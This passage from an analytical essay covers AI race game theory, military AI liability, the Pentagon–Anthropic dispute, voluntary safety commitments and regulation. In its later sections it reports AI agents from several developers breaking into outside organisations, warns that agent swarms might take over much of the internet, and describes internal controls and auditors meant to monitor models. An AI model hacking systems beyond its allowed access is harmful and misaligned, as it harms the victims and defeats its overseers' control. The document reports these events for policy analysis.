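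### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are each able to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AI works safely and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

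- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state choosing only between leading and following can therefore ignore it, however large D is. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π.

A state could also ask whether deploying is better for it than having no AGI at all. It would then wait until V reached [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The two states together lose 2D in a disaster, so their best joint threshold is [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and has a 90% chance of going safely. These invented figures give the following thresholds.

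| What the state considers | It deploys once V reaches (disaster costs each side $50 trillion) | It deploys once V reaches (disaster costs each side $100 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to lead or follow | $111 billion | $111 billion |
| Its own expected gain | $5.7 trillion | $11.2 trillion |
| Both states' expected gain | $11.2 trillion | $22.3 trillion |

Tan calls the range between the top two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The range widens as the disaster gets worse. But even a cautious state that never deployed at a loss to itself would go ahead at $5.7 trillion, half the value at which the two states together break even. Private loss is again smaller than total harm, because the state doesn't count the harm to its rival. The model also leaves out the harm to other countries.

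Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race because a country that holds back from a first strike normally survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In Tan's race, the follower suffers the same disaster as the leader.

That result depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy immediately, and just as dangerously, if the first state doesn't. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time. Suppose the 90% took ten years' work, and holding back would delay both states by one more year. By his formula, the risk of disaster would fall from 10% to 7.9%, which is worth about $1 trillion to each state when D is $50 trillion. The size of the disaster would then matter a great deal. Tan accepts that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a study by the research organisation RAND, in which states choose whether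 to start racing and can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

Distrust makes the problem worse. If a state believes its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%, it gains D(0.90 − 0.85), or $2.5 trillion, just by keeping the rival from going first. It would therefore deploy even an AI that was otherwise worth nothing. Both states can believe this about each other, and the incentive to deploy first is stronger for the state that fears disaster more.

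Tan proposes either fining whoever deploys an unsafe AI or sharing the prize. In the example, the fine would have to be $100 trillion, which no state could pay and no court could collect. Sharing would require giving the loser 49.5% of the AI's value. He predicts that a limited disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to adopt measures like these.

### Four kinds of race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which fear of disaster matters more. Two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own AI but develops it more slowly. When two equal states choose differently, the one that races has an 82% chance of winning.

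A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the states are equal and the winner takes everything (W = 1), each can expect 0.5 when both pause and 0.425 − 0.15C when both race. Both pausing is always better for them, but they may still be unable to reach that outcome. The paper's formulas give four possible situations, depending on C and on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ.

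| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Only racing is stable | Racing or pausing, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If both states make the same choice, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 gives it an 88% chance.

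Greater fear of catastrophe always moves the pair towards a pause. A small lead makes the leader readier to pause even if the laggard doesn't, but the laggard needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will stop, because a sprint is its best chance. With a larger lead, the leader can feel safe enough to pause alone while the laggard tries to overtake it, a case Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

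A smaller prize also makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a pause once C is above 0.8, and will pause without any trust once C is above 5.9. Doubling σ, the part that chance plays in the race, puts these boundaries at 0.8 and 2.2. Here σ is better understood as luck, because one of the two states always wins in the paper's formulas, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

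In this model, unlike Tan's, a state's restraint can change the outcome. Its rival may pause too, and even a state that pauses alone has some chance of winning with a safe AI. The model makes favorable assumptions about pausing, namely that a pause removes all the danger and that someone still gets superintelligence in the end.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite public letters, opinion polls, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and an executive order by President Biden. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so official estimates of the danger can evidently fall too.

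### What rivals know about each other

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies international races for risky technologies. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues described earlier implies that the United States and China would usually be safer if they knew each other's capabilities, but not if a small lead almost guaranteed winning the race.

In that model, the danger depends partly on the loser's precautions. These matter a great deal with military AI, because a country that comes second still has its weapons. A badly tested system in the weaker army could start a war that neither government wanted.

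Tan expects inspections to calm a race in its early years, when each state can see that the other is far from deployment. Near the end, inspections could have the opposite effect, because a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Unlike companies, governments also have military reasons to refuse inspections, since an inspector who can confirm that a weapon is safe may learn how to defeat it.

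### Who pays when military AI fails

States do much of their AI racing through companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports this in most of a series of role-playing games about AI. Companies' liability for military products therefore affects how carefully they build those products, and two Supreme Court decisions limit that liability in the United States.

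In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the court held that service members can't sue the federal government for injuries arising from their service. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because he couldn't get out through the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water. His father sued the manufacturer. The court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

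A soldier injured by a faulty AI system may have nobody to sue. Foreign civilians are usually no better off, because the law that allows claims against the US government excludes those arising from combat or from injuries suffered abroad.

*Boyle* may protect AI developers less than it protects helicopter makers. The court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. In that case the government has made no decision about the hatch, so the supplier has no special protection. A developer may likewise lack protection when the Pentagon buys an AI model in the same form as other customers do. The condition about warnings also gives suppliers a reason to report the dangers they know of, though not to look for new ones.

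The court also defended the immunity on economic grounds, because it expected contractors to add the cost of lawsuits to their prices, as AI providers do in Tsoy's model, so taxpayers would pay in the end. But if more dangerous products had carried higher prices, the government would at least have seen what those dangers cost.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses must still comply with the Act for those uses. The Act's preamble explains that defence policy belongs to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating military AI. But international law lacks detailed rules on the subject.

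Secrecy weakens the remaining pressures. A company that sells an unreliable chatbot may lose customers when reporters write about it, but outsiders may never hear of a failure in a classified system, and even the developer may not. Anthropic, for example, cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

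### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials a new AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk and did not limit the instruction to low-risk uses, although the strategy covers everything from office software to agents that help plan and carry out attacks.

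Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must report each month on how fast they deploy AI. They must also measure how much people use it and how much it helps their missions, and project funding will depend largely on these figures. The unclassified text doesn't require comparable figures on accidents or errors.

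This is the problem of unmeasured work that Holmström and Milgrom described in companies. The classified annexes may contain safeguards, and commanders still have their own reasons to test equipment. But Hegseth's strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre advised governments in 2021 to avoid because it might tempt others to take shortcuts.

The strategy also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which brought the department into conflict with one of its main suppliers.

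### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to remove most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

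Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth met him on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might enable spying or sabotage, or he might use emergency powers to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's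 products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

The government then used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, and the company challenged the labels in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis to believe it would sabotage its own models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust the company.

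In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that armed forces can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

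The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other law. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason to let Hegseth act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

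On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

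The dispute shows what a supplier can lose by insisting on more caution than its customer wants. In Tsoy's model, customers pay more for a safer product, but the Pentagon, a very large customer, treated a safety limit as a defect and tried to stop its other suppliers from dealing with Anthropic. A rival developer that doubts its own model's safety now has a reason to keep quiet. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, and the dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use it in them.

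### International rules on autonomous weapons

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resists binding rules.

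A shared rule can slow a race between states only if each believes the others are complying. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a few lines of software, which the drone's owner can change after the inspector leaves.

According to Annett's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, an analysis from the US National Defense University, another obstacle is that armed forces tend to give international norms a lower priority because the side that decides faster has an advantage. The planned rules would also leave out many dangers, such as an AI system giving a general bad advice during a crisis.

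### Armed forces that put safety first

Commanders have their own strong reasons to care about safety, because a weapon that fails in battle or kills its own crew is of little use to them. Scharre notes that military equipment often has to survive harsher conditions than civilian products, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the best example of what this can achieve. In April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy responded with strict rules for every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it return to the surface. Builders must document the material, work and tests for each part. Engineers outside the programme's management decide what is technically acceptable, so a manager who is behind schedule can't waive a requirement alone.

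A military can maintain high safety standards while competing with a rival. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the US Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since SUBSAFE, its submarine safety certification programme, began, it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been certified. The Navy achieved this during the Cold War, while competing with a Soviet fleet that had a much higher accident rate.

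SUBSAFE would be hard to copy for AI. Engineers know how to test a weld, but nobody can yet give comparable evidence that an AI model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation. The Navy itself suffers most of the harm when it loses a submarine, but it would suffer a much smaller share if an AI system killed foreign civilians or drew two countries into a war. The Navy also adopted SUBSAFE only after a disaster.

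Armed forces can leave a known safety flaw unrepaired even when it endangers their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper repair.

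The Patriot system had been in service for about two decades when the deaths occurred, so they did not result from a race to build it first. They suggest that a commander's wish for reliable weapons is not enough to ensure safety. SUBSAFE added people whose only job was safety and gave them veto power.

### Is slowing down the greater danger?

Hegseth's answer to all such worries is "speed wins", a phrase he repeated in a speech at SpaceX, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organisation, similarly argued against pausing AI development, saying that a pause by the United States alone would hand an "enormous advantage to China".

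The Patriot's history gives this view some support. In February 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi missile because of an error in its software clock, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers had already written a correction, which reached the base the next day. Military purchasing is also often very slow. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from idea to first operational deployment. Faster contracts and updates could save lives without any cut in testing.

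The argument has limits, because time saved on testing is lost if the product then has to be redesigned. Skipping tests did not get the V-22 aircraft into service sooner. After another fatal crash in December 2000, the Marine Corps grounded it for well over a year, and it entered service only in 2007.

How much risk is worth accepting also depends on what the AI is for. Suppose two more months of testing would lower the chance of a serious failure from 3% to 1%. For a tool that orders spare parts, where a failure might cost $50 million, the tests are worth $1 million, and it may be better to skip them. For a system whose failure could start a war costing $10 trillion, the same tests are worth $200 billion. Always putting speed first would be a mistake in at least one of these cases.

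The argument is strongest if a rival is sure to race whatever the United States does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state facing an equal rival that races should pause alone only if a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that puts the ratio lower than that is right, by its own estimate, to keep racing. But its rival can reason the same way. If both then speed up equally, neither gains a lead and both bear the extra risk.

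## What has voluntary safety effort delivered so far?

American AI companies still make most of their safety decisions themselves, so their record is a test of the theory. If developers bear only part of the harm they cause and lose customers when they slow down, we would expect them to adopt safety measures that are cheap or help sell their products, weaken expensive promises that rivals don't match, and avoid any promises about how fast they develop AI. The best evidence against the theory would be a company that gave up much of its lead without pressure from the law or bad publicity.

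The record up to December 2026 mostly fits, although companies have paused training more often than the theory would suggest.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight public commitments on safety, and Apple signed up in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

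The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

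Cost may not fully explain which promises companies kept, although they appear to have kept the cheap ones and neglected the expensive ones. A developer's weights are among its most valuable property, so it has strong commercial reasons to guard them. The low score for weight security may reflect secrecy about security more than a lack of it, and some of the 16 companies barely develop models at all. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws cost little by comparison, yet half the companies scored zero on that commitment.

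The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. They mainly criticize the White House for creating no way to monitor whether companies kept their word.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

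| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Published safety policies | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Testing for risks | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

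Among the other four companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The leading companies get their best grades for publishing information and their worst for planning how to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The theory predicts this, because publishing is cheaper. However, the low grades for planning partly reflect the state of the science, since nobody yet knows how to write a convincing plan for controlling such an AI.

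The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge. The experts assigned the grades using indicators the institute chose. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and another for answering the institute's questionnaire.

These two indicators can't explain the wide gap between Anthropic, which scored 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, and Mistral, which scored 0.33. Competition alone doesn't push every company down to the same level. The three companies with the strongest models also have the best grades. This order resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

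### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers once went further and promised to stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by how dangerous they are. A model that could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon needed stronger protection. If Anthropic couldn't provide it immediately, the policy called for temporary measures such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

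The policy had a small test in February 2025. Shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make such weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, he ordered thorough tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. No law required the delay and the public didn't know about the danger, so Anthropic seems to have acted out of conscience, or at least respect for a written policy, though the delay cost it little.

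Since then the largest developers have loosened such promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not significantly raise the overall risk. Anthropic had committed to pause even if its competitors did not, but in 2026 it committed only to consider a pause, depending on what they do. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this happened before governments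 had put a lasting alternative in place.

The new wording is the clearest success for the theory, because it makes a company's caution depend on its rivals' caution. The change has a reasonable defence, since in Gan's model slowing down alone hurts a lab badly and does much less good than a common rule. A company that expects to break a promise to pause on its own does better to say so in advance.

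Conditional promises can support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each will slow down for as long as the other does. But the companies' new clauses mostly let a company relax its commitments when a rival is careless, without binding it to slow down when a rival is careful. Several companies have said they would support a joint pause, but the institute found that none had offered to move first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

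### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and develop faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might therefore need time to respond, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

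The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi reprinted a rough count by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

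Insiders described the same problem that appears in the race models. Their testimony is valuable because they see the pressure every day, although blaming competition is also a convenient excuse. The companies gave up almost nothing by endorsing the statement. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not yet call for any of them to slow down.

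In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models are far more informative, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

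Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The limits on speed, which would be a far greater sacrifice for the company, depended on its competitors agreeing to them.

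Other chief executives took similar positions on a joint slowdown. Hassabis had backed a joint pause in January, and Altman had said in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Elon Musk's xAI had not joined the July statement, but Musk signed the much milder agreement that followed.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

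1. Internal controls would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team would check that the controls work and see that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them as well.
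4. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Their text leaves room to turn the steps into law later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

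The outside auditors are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which nobody was assigned to check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore look for a lenient auditor, and the companies don't have to publish the results.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't change what a lab gains by going faster. Better safety work may even lead labs to speed up. In Gan's illustrative model, if the audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise the share of computing power that they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. That is still nine percentage points lower, so an agreement can be worth having even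 if it doesn't limit the labs' speed.

Gan doubts that a voluntary promise about speed would last either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. A promise could last longer if rivals could see a breach and retaliate, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's. The accord does little to help rivals detect a breach, because its auditors check safety controls and not how fast a company is moving.

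The public record since September contains little information about compliance. Amodei reported in November that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, but he had promised them access before he signed the accord. Outsiders cannot reliably tell how far the other five companies have complied as long as the auditors' findings can stay private.

### Were the pauses costly?

Developers have nevertheless delayed their own models several times.

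| When | What the company did | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for tests | About a week | A warning from its safety staff |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test |
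| September 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October release | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic put off training its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident |

OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved in the break-in, but it gave up less than the shutdown suggests because it had never meant to release the prototype. Anthropic probably gave up more for its security work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, before any of the summer's disclosures. That is nearly 3% of its staff by thezvi's count.

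Anthropic's decision to delay training is the hardest case for the theory. Amodei announced on November 30 that pretraining, the first stage of training, would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

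Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the cost of such a delay. If one of three evenly matched labs finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 31%. Together with the later payoff, this lowers the lab's expected gain by nearly 4%, not counting any improvement in safety. For a company worth about $2 trillion, that would be more than $70 billion. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. Shares move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it suggests they didn't think it ruinous.

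The delay also has to be weighed against Anthropic's pace. A few weeks before the announcement, the testing organisation METR, which had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at that pace would bring about 77% more improvement than a year at the old one. Anthropic has delayed one model, but no developer has accepted a general limit on speed.

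### Publicity, law or conscience?

Publicity explains much of what happened in the summer. Hugging Face detected the break-in and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Private warnings seem to have had less effect. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

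Law has also contributed to safety work that looks voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Nolan reported that the American government also used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for several weeks, about as long as the company's voluntary pause that summer.

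Written promises have also had some effect, since OpenAI's own safety policy required a pause in August. The timing makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from the scandal's.

Companies have mixed motives for admitting outside evaluators. Doing so costs little money and helps a company regain trust after an incident. But it also exposes the company to unwelcome findings, and rivals and regulators would very much like to know METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them.

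Conscience is the most plausible explanation for the small delay in February 2025, and may well explain the longer one in November 2026. But by November Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. It had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also asked Congress for new laws. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Nolan after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's promise to wait beyond January if necessary will be a harder test, especially if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

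## Which kinds of regulation answer which failure?

Different arguments for regulating AI support different rules. Developers who had to pay for every harm would still race to win one another's customers, and a limit on the pace of new models would not help someone defrauded with an old one.

| Failure | Instrument that addresses it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Damages after the harm, or a tax before it | Courts have to trace the harm, and a tax collector has to estimate the risk |
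| Inability to pay | Safety rules and approval before release | The regulator has to know how much safety is enough |
| Racing | One limit on speed for all competitors | Foreign developers and secret progress |
| Hidden information | Compulsory tests, incident reports, outside evaluators | Findings change little unless someone can act on them |
| Too little safety research | Subsidies and public research | Developers can relabel product work as safety work |
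| Military exemption | Safety officials with a veto inside the armed forces, agreements between states | Secrecy, and software that inspectors can't reliably check |

### Lawsuits afterwards or rules in advance?

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four tests for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it.

1. **Who knows more about the danger?** If companies know more than the regulator, liability is better, because it lets them choose the precautions. Developers know far more than governments about their own models, but they don't know how likely a catastrophe is either. A regulator could also pool reports from all of them. A prompt report of Gemini's break-ins in May, for example, might have warned OpenAI before July.
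2. **Can the company pay?** If it can't, the threat of damages is too weak. The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but not for the worst catastrophes.
3. **Would anyone sue?** Some victims may never learn which model harmed them, and Hugging Face, which did, chose not to sue.
4. **Which costs less to run?** Courts act only after an accident, while a regulator also has to inspect companies that never cause one. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that victims receive only about half of the money that American tort cases award.

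For catastrophic risk, the second and third tests clearly favour rules set in advance. The fourth does too, since there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. For everyday accidents at the thousands of businesses that use AI, lawsuits look better on most tests. Shavell expected many dangerous activities to need both, and he didn't think obeying the rules should automatically protect a company from a lawsuit.

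### What a tax collector would have to know

In the opening example, the right Pigouvian tax equals the expected loss to outsiders, so it falls as the developer raises its safety effort. To calculate the tax, the tax office must know the total harm, the share the developer would bear anyway, the probability of disaster at each level of effort, and the developer's actual effort. Even if it gets everything else right, an error in the probability will make the tax too high or too low.

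| Tax office's estimate of the risk | Developer's safety effort | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $139 million | $5.1 billion |
| A tenth of the true risk | $383 million | $1.9 billion |
| Correct | $782 million | $1.0 billion |
| Ten times the true risk | $1,236 million | $1.3 billion |

Even a badly mistaken tax is much better than none here. But setting the tax at the highest estimate raises the developer's expected cost, including the tax, from about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion. A developer that expected to earn $1.2 billion from the model would then cancel it, and the public would lose any benefits it would have received for free.

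Measuring effort is harder. If the tax office can't tell a careful developer from a careless one and taxes both equally, the developer stays at $139 million, because more effort wouldn't lower its tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers taxes on electricity, computing power, profits and tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. All of these are easier to measure than safety, but taxing them would mainly reduce the amount of AI rather than make companies build it more carefully. Such taxes suit harms that grow with use, such as the strain that data centres put on the electricity grid. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

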